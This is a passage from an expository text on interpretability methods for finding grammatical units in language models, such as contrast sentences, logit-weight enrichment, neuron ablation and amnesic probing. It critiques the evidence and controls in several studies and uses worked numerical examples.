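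Another approach is to change one part of a sentence and see whether the unit's activation changes. Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaLens*, applied this to 145 linguistic phenomena in English and Chinese, using SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. For each phenomenon, they wrote 50 sentences that contained it and a second version of each sentence that didn't, changing as little as possible and trying to preserve the meaning. To remove the passive, for example, they would replace *is eaten* with *eats*.

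For each feature $k$, they calculated the average difference in activation between the original sentence $s_i^+$ and the edited one $s_i^-$:

$$\mathrm{EALE}_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(a_k(s_i^+)-a_k(s_i^-)\big)$$

They kept the features whose average difference, ignoring its sign, was in the top quarter. Each feature then counted as on or off in each sentence, depending on whether its activation reached a threshold. For an invented feature and 50 pairs, the counts might be:

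| | On in edited sentence | Off in edited sentence |
|---|---|---|
| On in original | 5 | 30 |
| Off in original | 3 | 12 |

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share of pairs with the feature on in the original, among those where it is off in the edited version. Here it is 30/42, or 0.71. The probability of necessity (PN) is the share of pairs with the feature off in the edited version, among those where it is on in the original. Here it is 30/35, or 0.86. Their harmonic mean is the Feature Representation Confidence:

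$$\mathrm{FRC}=\frac{2\cdot \mathrm{PS}\cdot \mathrm{PN}}{\mathrm{PS}+\mathrm{PN}}$$

Jing and colleagues ranked the features by feature representation confidence (FRC) and had GPT-4o check the activation patterns of the top ten. The features selected for English had an average FRC of 0.75 for word forms and 0.82 for syntax. These averages probably overestimate how the features would score on new sentences, because the features were selected and scored on the same sentence pairs.

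FRC also leaves out the three pairs in which the feature is on only in the edited sentence. Suppose that, of 50 pairs, a feature is on only in the original sentence in 20, only in the edited sentence in 20, in both in five and in neither in five. PS, PN and FRC are all 0.80, even though the feature is on equally often in original and edited sentences (25 each). The earlier filter on average differences will usually remove such a feature, but reporting all four counts is safer.

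Jing and colleagues count a feature as on if its activation reaches a threshold, the feature's median activation over the whole corpus. Taken literally, this fails for a feature that is inactive in more than half of the sentences, because its median is zero and it would count as on everywhere. Using the median of the nonzero activations would avoid this.

Contrast sentences can mislead when an edit changes more than the category being tested. One example in *LinguaLens* changes "I like these books" to "I like these book" to remove the plural. This also removes the letter *-s* and makes the sentence ungrammatical, so a feature that responds to either change could look like a plural feature. Adding pairs such as "I like these children" and "I like this child" would help separate the plural from its usual ending.

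For nouns and verbs, a better pair is "his addiction to drink" and "his decision to drink". *Drink* is a noun in the first phrase and a verb in the second, but follows *to* in both. The phrases differ only in their second word, which a left-to-right model has already read when it reaches *drink*. A noun unit should be more active on *drink* after *addiction* than after *decision*. A researcher would still need many pairs with different words, because a unit that responds to the topic of addiction could produce the same result.

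Testing a feature in a second language can help rule out the possibility that it responds only to spelling. Jing and colleagues matched 24 English phenomena with Chinese ones and measured what share of the English features also appeared in the Chinese set. The overlap was lower for word forms and syntax than for meaning and conversational use, as would be expected if many grammatical features followed the forms of one language. But the grammars of English and Chinese differ considerably, and only two of the 24 pairs concerned word forms. A feature that responds only to English nouns could still represent a category specific to English.

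## Testing what a unit promotes and whether the model uses it

The tests so far show when a unit fires, but not how it affects the model's predictions. To measure that effect, researchers can calculate which tokens the unit promotes, or change its activation and observe the output.

### From a direction to a list of words

At the last step, a transformer compares its activation vector with a stored vector $u_t$ for each token $t$ in its vocabulary. The dot product of the two is the token's logit, a score that the model converts into a probability. A sparse feature with direction $d_i$ and activation $f_i$ contributes $f_i d_i$ to the activation vector in its layer. If this contribution reached the last step unchanged, it would add $f_i\,s_i(t)$ to the logit of token $t$, where

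$$s_i(t)=u_t\cdot d_i$$

This gives each feature a weight for every token in the vocabulary without running any text through the model. The same calculation works for a neuron, with its output weights in place of $d_i$.

Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.5 for every noun and 0 for everything else. An activation of 4 then adds 2 to the logit of each noun, which multiplies the odds that the next token is a noun by $e^2$, or about 7.4. If the probability of a noun was 20%, it rises to 65%.

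In practice, later layers take the contribution as input and may change their own outputs in response, and the model rescales the whole vector before comparing it with the tokens. The weights therefore describe only a feature's direct effect, and they are a better guide to its total effect in late layers than in early ones.

### Testing whether a feature promotes a part of speech

A list of the ten most promoted tokens has the same weakness as a list of top activations, because it leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. Enrichment analysis uses the whole vocabulary. The method comes from genetics, where biologists use it to test whether a known set of genes, such as those involved in insulin signalling, is concentrated at the top of a ranking.

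For tokens, a researcher sorts the vocabulary by $s_i(t)$ and walks down the list. A running total goes up at each token that belongs to the set, such as past-tense verbs, and down at each token that doesn't. With $m$ tokens in the set and $N$ in the vocabulary, the simplest version of the total after $k$ tokens is

$$R(k)=\frac{\text{set tokens in the top }k}{m}-\frac{\text{other tokens in the top }k}{N-m}$$

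The enrichment score is the highest value that $R(k)$ reaches. It equals recall minus the false alarm rate at the best possible threshold.

GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens. If a set contains 216 past-tense verbs and half of them are among the 1,000 most promoted tokens, the total at that point is 0.50 − 892/50,041, or about 0.48. A random set of 216 tokens would score above 0.08 only about 5% of the time. For a set of 413 tokens, the 5% threshold is about 0.06, so scores for sets of different sizes are not directly comparable.

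Researchers have tried this on SAE features from layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using NLTK to sort the vocabulary into types of verb. They looked at the 5,000 features whose weights were most skewed towards positive values. A feature that promotes verbs ending in *-ing* scored highest. The analysis was exploratory and had no p-values, so the individual examples are more informative than the ranking.

The examples also show the main difficulty, which is that the tagger has to label each token without a sentence around it. NLTK labelled *Viking*, *Ring* and *String* as *-ing* verbs, and these mistakes lowered the feature's score because it did not promote those tokens. Another feature scored high for both past-tense verbs and past participles. English spells most of these the same way, so *walked* alone could be either. Pairs such as *began* and *begun*, or *saw* and *seen*, would separate the two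 categories.

Nouns are even harder, because words like *work*, *drink* and *play* can also be verbs. A better way to build the sets is to tag running text and count how often each token gets each tag. The noun set could then include only tokens that are nouns in, say, at least 90% of their uses.

Leading spaces cause another problem, because about 33,000 of GPT-2's tokens begin with a space. Some features promote nearly all of these and suppress the rest. Suppose the 216 past-tense verbs all begin with a space. A feature that ranks every token with a space above every token without one, but has no preference for verbs, would score about

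$$1-\frac{33{,}135-216}{50{,}257-216}\approx0.34$$

This is four times the limit for a random set. The comparison should therefore use random sets of tokens that also begin with a space and are about as common as the verbs.

GPT-2 also uses the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them. A feature that represents the current word can therefore have a high weight for that word, even if the feature doesn't help predict it. One GPT-2 feature with high weights for girls' names often fires on girls' names, including the last piece of *Carole*. It may predict a name or only represent the one the model has just read. To tell these apart, a researcher can check whether a name follows when the feature fires, or switch the feature off and see whether names become less likely.

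### What labels based on activations leave out

Most published labels for SAE features summarise the text on which the features fire. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue that such a label can't specify what changes in the model when the feature is switched off. A feature labelled "fires on determiners" could promote nouns, promote adjectives, or have no effect on the next word.

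They calculated two lists of weights for each feature. One uses the decoder and shows which tokens the feature promotes. The other compares the encoder with the vectors for input tokens and shows which tokens tend to activate the feature. The two lists gave similar results in Gemma 2, which also shares its token vectors between input and output, but not in Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate vectors. Almost no features in the first layers promoted a recognisable group of tokens, compared with more than half in the last layer. The input lists showed the reverse. An early feature in Llama may therefore be a good noun detector even if the words it promotes look random.

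Liu and Deng counted a group of tokens as recognisable if the top ten had similar spellings and similar vectors, and the feature's influence was concentrated on few tokens. Averaged over layers, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed all three tests for the tokens they promote. That share depends on the cutoffs, which were set at the median values of one layer. Features for variants of one word, such as *freezer*, *freezing* and *frozen*, are also more likely to pass. A feature that promoted thousands of different nouns equally would probably fail, so the result doesn't show how many features promote a part of speech.

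Liu and Deng then checked the weights by intervening on the features. For up to 100 features per layer that had passed the tests, they took the text on which each feature fired most strongly, set its activation to zero, and measured the change in the logit of its most promoted token. They did the same with a feature that had failed the tests but fired at the same position. The passing feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. Its median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1 logits, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the failing feature. In these layers, the weights predicted an effect on the output.

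Other features act through attention, the mechanism that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Switching off features that the weights had linked to attention changed the next layer's attention pattern far more than switching off comparison features did. A determiner feature could work this way, for instance by helping the model link a later noun to its determiner. The model would then use the feature even though it didn't directly promote any group of tokens.

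### Neurons that help to predict the next part of speech

Saki Norouzi and colleagues searched Llama-3-8B for neurons that contribute to predicting nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. They sampled 500,000 sentence fragments of at least three words and used the filter described earlier to keep only those whose next word had a predictable part of speech. From these, they chose 2,000 fragments followed by nouns, 2,000 by verbs, 500 by adjectives and 300 by adverbs. They used half of the chosen fragments to select neurons and the other half to test them.

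They scored each neuron with integrated gradients, which estimates how much the neuron contributes to a prediction. The method raises the neuron's activation from zero to its actual value $\bar f$ in $m$ steps and adds up the slope of the predicted probability $P$ along the way:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\bar f}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial P\big(\tfrac{k}{m}\bar f\big)}{\partial f}$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the next word belongs to the category, and $m$ was 10. If the neuron's activation is 3 and the slope is 0.02 at every step, the score is 0.06, which means the neuron accounts for about six percentage points of the probability.

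For each fragment, they kept the top 5% of each layer's 14,336 neurons, or about 700 per layer. They then counted how often each neuron made the top 5% and chose the 100 most frequent neurons per layer for each part of speech. Because many neurons were chosen for more than one part of speech, this left between 150 and 246 distinct neurons per layer and 6,623 in total. A chi-squared test on the counts for the four categories reduced the total to 5,228.

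To test these neurons, they trained a classifier for each layer on the other half of the fragments. It predicted the part of speech of the next word using only which of the selected neurons were in the top 5% for that fragment. Average accuracy was 0.84, compared with about 0.42 for always guessing "noun", and average macro-F1 was 0.76. Accuracy rose from 0.73 in the first five layers to 0.92 in the last five.

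Finally, they disabled all 5,228 neurons, about 1.1% of the neurons in these layers, and counted how often the predicted word changed to another part of speech. As a control, they disabled the same number of random neurons in each layer.

| Original prediction | Random neurons disabled | Selected neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 4.1% | 59.2% |
| Verb | 4.5% | 46.3% |
| Adverb | 0.85% | 37% |
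| Noun | 4.9% | 22.3% |

Saki Norouzi and colleagues conclude that some neurons are specialised for grammar and play a crucial role in encoding it.

### How much of this result is about grammar

The statistical filter adds little support. Neurons enter the test because they appeared often for some part of speech, and the test then uses the same fragments to check whether their appearances are unevenly distributed, which is the circular selection described earlier. Nearly four fifths of the neurons passed. Even a neuron with a weak preference would pass, such as one that appears in 55% of noun fragments, 45% of verb fragments and half of the others.

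The paper also reports the classifier's scores with and without the filter. The two sets of scores match to two decimal places in nearly every layer, on both the training and the test data. They match even in the last layer, where the filter removed 105 of 202 neurons. A match this close may be a mistake in the table, so it is hard to tell what the filter contributed.

A bigger problem is that the classifier's input already depends on the answer it has to find. The classifier works from scores rather than activations, and the paper defines a neuron's score as its contribution to the probability of the next word's category. Suppose one neuron promotes nouns, another promotes verbs, and both are equally active in two fragments. If the next word is a noun in the first fragment and a verb in the second, the noun neuron will rank higher in the first and the verb neuron in the second, although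 their activations haven't changed.

This could explain part of the high accuracy, and perhaps part of its rise in later layers, where a neuron's effect on the output is more direct. A fairer test would give the classifier the neurons' activations and compare it with one that gets only the last word of the fragment, because after *the* or *to*, that word alone is often enough to predict whether a noun or a verb comes next.

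The ablation doesn't have this problem, and its effects are large, but random neurons are a weak comparison. A neuron's score adds up the slopes from zero to its actual activation, which approximates how much the probability would change if the neuron were set to zero. Choosing high-scoring neurons therefore means choosing those with the largest ablation effects. Ablating them should do more damage than ablating random neurons, whether or not they have anything to do with grammar.

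The 1,395 neurons that failed the chi-squared test would be a better comparison, since they also contributed often to predictions but showed no clear preference for a part of speech. If disabling 1,395 of the neurons that passed changed the tag much more often than disabling these, that would be better evidence that the passing neurons have a grammatical role.

Disabling all the neurons together also doesn't show whether any of them are specific to one category. If there are noun neurons, disabling only those should affect nouns more than verbs. The experiment measured only whether the part of speech changed, so a model that had started to produce nonsense would also have counted as a success. The results show that these neurons matter to the model's predictions, but they could be generally important rather than grammatical.

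### Information that the model holds but doesn't use

Antverg and Belinkov warn against judging neurons only by how well they predict a grammatical property, because the model may not use that information. To test whether it does, they changed the highest-ranked neurons in multilingual BERT and looked at the word the model produced. They studied properties such as tense, number and gender in English, Spanish and French. The original word was left visible, so an unchanged model would normally return it.

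The measure of success was the share of predictions with the correct lemma (the dictionary form of the word) but the wrong value of the property. For tense, changing *makes* to *made* counts as a success, but changing it to *make* or *prepared* does not. This measure distinguishes an effect on grammar from general damage.

Setting neurons to zero worked badly. In most cases, switching off about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, caused no additional errors. When errors appeared, few were of the right kind. Many predictions became common words such as *and*, and after 600 to 700 neurons were switched off, most errors were nonsensical punctuation. In some cases, switching off the lowest-ranked neurons first even gave better results.

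They then tried moving each neuron towards its typical value for another category. If $q_j(t)$ is the average activation of neuron $j$ on words with value $t$, the new activation is

$$h'_j=h_j+\alpha_j\big(q_j(t')-q_j(t)\big)$$

where $t'$ is the desired value. The coefficient $\alpha_j$ is largest for the highest-ranked neuron, where they set it to 8, and falls towards zero down the ranking. For Spanish gender in layer 2, moving 50 neurons produced the right kind of error in 37% of predictions and some error in 49%. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero produced 0% and 1%.

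The table shows layer 12 results for the three ranking methods described earlier. Each cell gives the share of successful changes at the point where changing more neurons stopped helping much, with the number of neurons changed in brackets.

| Property | Linear probe | Gaussian classifier | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
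| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The Gaussian classifier, which was best at finding small sets of neurons for prediction, did worst in tests of what the model uses. Probeless usually did best in these tests, although it came third in prediction. The two kinds of ranking overlapped, so the information a probe can find and the information the model uses are related but not the same.

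The comparison favours Probeless, though. Probeless selects the neurons with the largest differences between averages, and the intervention moves each neuron in proportion to that difference, so Probeless tends to make a larger change with the same number of neurons. Comparing the methods at the same total size of change would be fairer.

The changes are also far outside the normal range. If the highest-ranked neuron averages 2 on masculine words and 1 on feminine words, an activation of 2.3 becomes 2.3 − 8, or −5.7. Such a large change shows that the model's output is sensitive to the neuron, but it is less clear how much the ordinary difference between 2 and 1 matters.

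A researcher who had only ablated the 50 neurons, by setting them to zero, would have concluded that the model didn't use them for gender. If one intervention on a unit has no effect, that is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the unit.

### Removing a part of speech from the whole layer

Amnesic probing asks whether the model needs the information at all, wherever it is stored. Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced it in 2021. The method removes a property from a layer's activations and checks whether the model's predictions get worse. They removed it with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict the property and then deletes the direction $w$ that the classifier uses:

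$$x'=x-(x\cdot w)\,w$$

Here $w$ has length 1. Afterwards every word has the value zero along $w$, so that direction no longer separates nouns from verbs. The method then trains another classifier on what is left and repeats until classifiers fail.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated part of the experiment on BERT and compared INLP with two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE. Mean projection removes one direction per tag, the difference between the average activation on words with the tag and the average on all other words. LEACE also removes few directions, and it provably prevents any linear classifier from recovering the property.

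The original model predicted 94.1% of words correctly. The table shows its accuracy, in percent, after each method removed 12 coarse or 45 fine-grained tags, and after removing the same number of random directions.

| Method | Coarse tags removed | Random directions | Fine tags removed | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 73.0 | 90.2 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| Mean projection | 86.9 | 94.1 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
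| LEACE | 90.2 | 94.0 | 71.0 | 94.0 |

Using INLP to remove fine tags from BERT's activations lowered accuracy from 94% to 15%, but removing as many random directions lowered it even further, so the drop alone doesn't show that BERT depends heavily on parts of speech. INLP removed 765 directions from activations with only 768 dimensions, and removing that many random directions leaves almost nothing. Elazar and colleagues had obtained a more favourable comparison in 2021, with 12% accuracy after removing the tags and 56% after removing random directions, but the random removal already did a lot of damage.

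Removing the tags with mean projection or LEACE lowers performance, while removing random directions hardly affects it. This is much better evidence that BERT uses something related to parts of speech. Deleting the coarse tags lowers performance by 4 to 21 percentage points, depending on the removal method.

The random control is imperfect because activations usually vary more along the directions that separate tags than along an average random direction, so removing the tag directions takes away more of the signal. A stricter control would remove directions along which activations vary as much as they do along the tag directions. Tags also correlate with other properties, such as word frequency, so removing the difference between determiners and nouns removes part of the difference between common and rare words.

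A second control gives the correct tags back to the model, which should restore accuracy if the missing tags caused the damage. Accuracy was then about 97% for mean projection and LEACE with both tagsets, and 92% for INLP with the fine tags. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues take this as a sign that the newer methods remove less unrelated information. But 97% is higher than the original 94.1%, so the correct tags seem to do more than replace what the model lost.

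The effect also differed by word class. In a separate test with the coarse tags, either of the newer methods reduced accuracy on determiners by 68 percentage points, from 88% to 21%. Accuracy on verbs didn't change, and accuracy on nouns changed by at most 5 points. This fits the idea that grammar largely determines function words, while choosing the right noun or verb depends more on meaning. However, judging from the percentages, the test may have included as few as 34 determiners and five conjunctions, so the exact size of the drops is uncertain.

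Amnesic probing changes directions that are spread across many neurons, so it can't show that a particular noun neuron matters. But it can help interpret the result of switching off a single neuron. If removing all linear information about nouns from a layer has no effect, a large effect from switching off one noun neuron in that layer probably comes from something else the neuron does.

### Changing the number of a verb

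Grammatical agreement is a good test of whether a model uses a feature, because the correct output changes predictably. For example, "the men in the park" takes *are*, while "the man in the park" takes *is*. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) uses agreement to study how plural features on a noun affect a later verb.

The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model, with SAEs trained on the output of each part of each layer. Removing certain plural features from *men* made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to a singular noun made it produce plural ones. Results in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b were similar. Showing the effect in both directions is stronger evidence than ablation alone, because general damage to the model is unlikely to turn *is* into *are*.

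Features for singular nouns were less effective. Solinsky and Pakhomov suggest that the model marks plural nouns and treats unmarked nouns as singular. If so, finding a weak singular feature when looking for a matching pair doesn't mean the researcher missed a stronger one, since the model may not need one.

They also found that some of the features Pythia uses to mark plural nouns don't affect the verb. All of the plural features could score well on tagged text, but changing some of them would not stop the model from predicting *are*. Sparse features, too, can therefore encode information that the model doesn't use for a given choice. A feature that doesn't affect the verb may still serve another purpose, such as helping the model choose between *this* and *these*.

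Two of their findings show why such tests need varied examples. One feature seemed to respond to plural nouns for people, such as *children*, rather than to plurals in general. Another affected the verb only when other words separated the verb from its subject. Testing only "the children play" would have made the first feature look like a general plural feature and missed the effect of the second.

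The choice of verb matters too. *Is* and *are* often come before an *-ing* form, and *has* and *have* before a past participle. A feature that affects the choice between these constructions could distort results from either pair. One solution is to average over a set $V$ of many verbs:

$$B=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\log\frac{P(v_{\text{plural}})}{P(v_{\text{singular}})}$$

A positive $B$ means that plural forms are more likely on average. If an intervention changes $B$ from 2 to −2, the typical odds change from about 7 to 1 in favour of a plural form to about 7 to 1 against it. For parts of speech, a researcher can similarly compare the total probability of many nouns with that of many verbs.

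### What a good control looks like

Suppose a researcher has found 50 units that help predict nouns. Comparing them with 50 random units is rarely enough, because random units may hardly ever be active. Each comparison unit should come from the same layer as the noun unit it is matched with, fire about as often and as strongly on the test tokens, and add a vector of similar length to the model's activations. If the researcher chose the noun units for their influence on predictions, the comparison units should have similar influence on other kinds of predictions.

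Liu and Deng partly do this by using comparison features from the same layer that fire at the same position and have directions of similar length. But switching a feature off removes its activation multiplied by its direction, so the activations should match too. This matters in their experiment because each tested feature had its highest activation on the chosen text.

The researcher should also measure predictions that the units ought not to affect. In this invented example, each number is the share of predictions that change to another part of speech:

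| | Model had predicted a noun | Model had predicted a verb |
|---|---|---|
| Noun units off | 30% | 6% |
| Matched units off | 8% | 7% |

Switching off the noun units raises the figure for nouns by 22 percentage points and lowers the figure for verbs by one point, a difference of 23 points. If the verb column had shown 28% for the noun units, the effect on verbs would have been nearly as large, and "noun units" would have been the wrong name. It also helps to report the model's average loss on ordinary text and read some of its output, because a broken model makes many kinds of mistake at once.

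The replacement value also affects the result. Zero is a natural choice for an SAE feature, which is off most of the time. But if a neuron averages 3 on all words and 3.5 on nouns, setting it to zero on nouns removes 3.5 on average, and only 0.5 of that distinguishes nouns from the average word. Setting it to 3 removes only that 0.5.

With SAE features, there is one more source of error. If the researcher replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the output changes even before she switches anything off, because the reconstruction is imperfect. Subtracting only the feature's contribution from the original activations avoids this:

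$$x'=x-f_i\,d_i$$

### Backup units

Even a well-controlled ablation can miss a unit that the model uses. Suppose units A and B both signal that a noun comes next, and the model needs only one of them. Switching off either one alone changes 1% of predictions, so each looks unimportant, but switching off both changes 40%.

Later layers can also make up for the loss. *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?* (2022), a study of how translation models handle idioms, notes that when amnesic probing removes information from lower layers, higher layers could recover it. For example, if a researcher switches off a noun feature on *dog* in layer 3, layer 4 may rebuild the noun information from the word and its context.

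To look for backup units, the researcher can switch off groups of units with similar directions or firing patterns and compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. In the example, the joint effect is 40% and the sum is 2%. She can also record which later units become more active after the ablation, then repeat the ablation while holding those units at their original values. If the effect grows, those units were probably compensating. Matched groups of the same size need the same treatment, because switching off many unrelated units can also do more damage than the sum of their separate effects.
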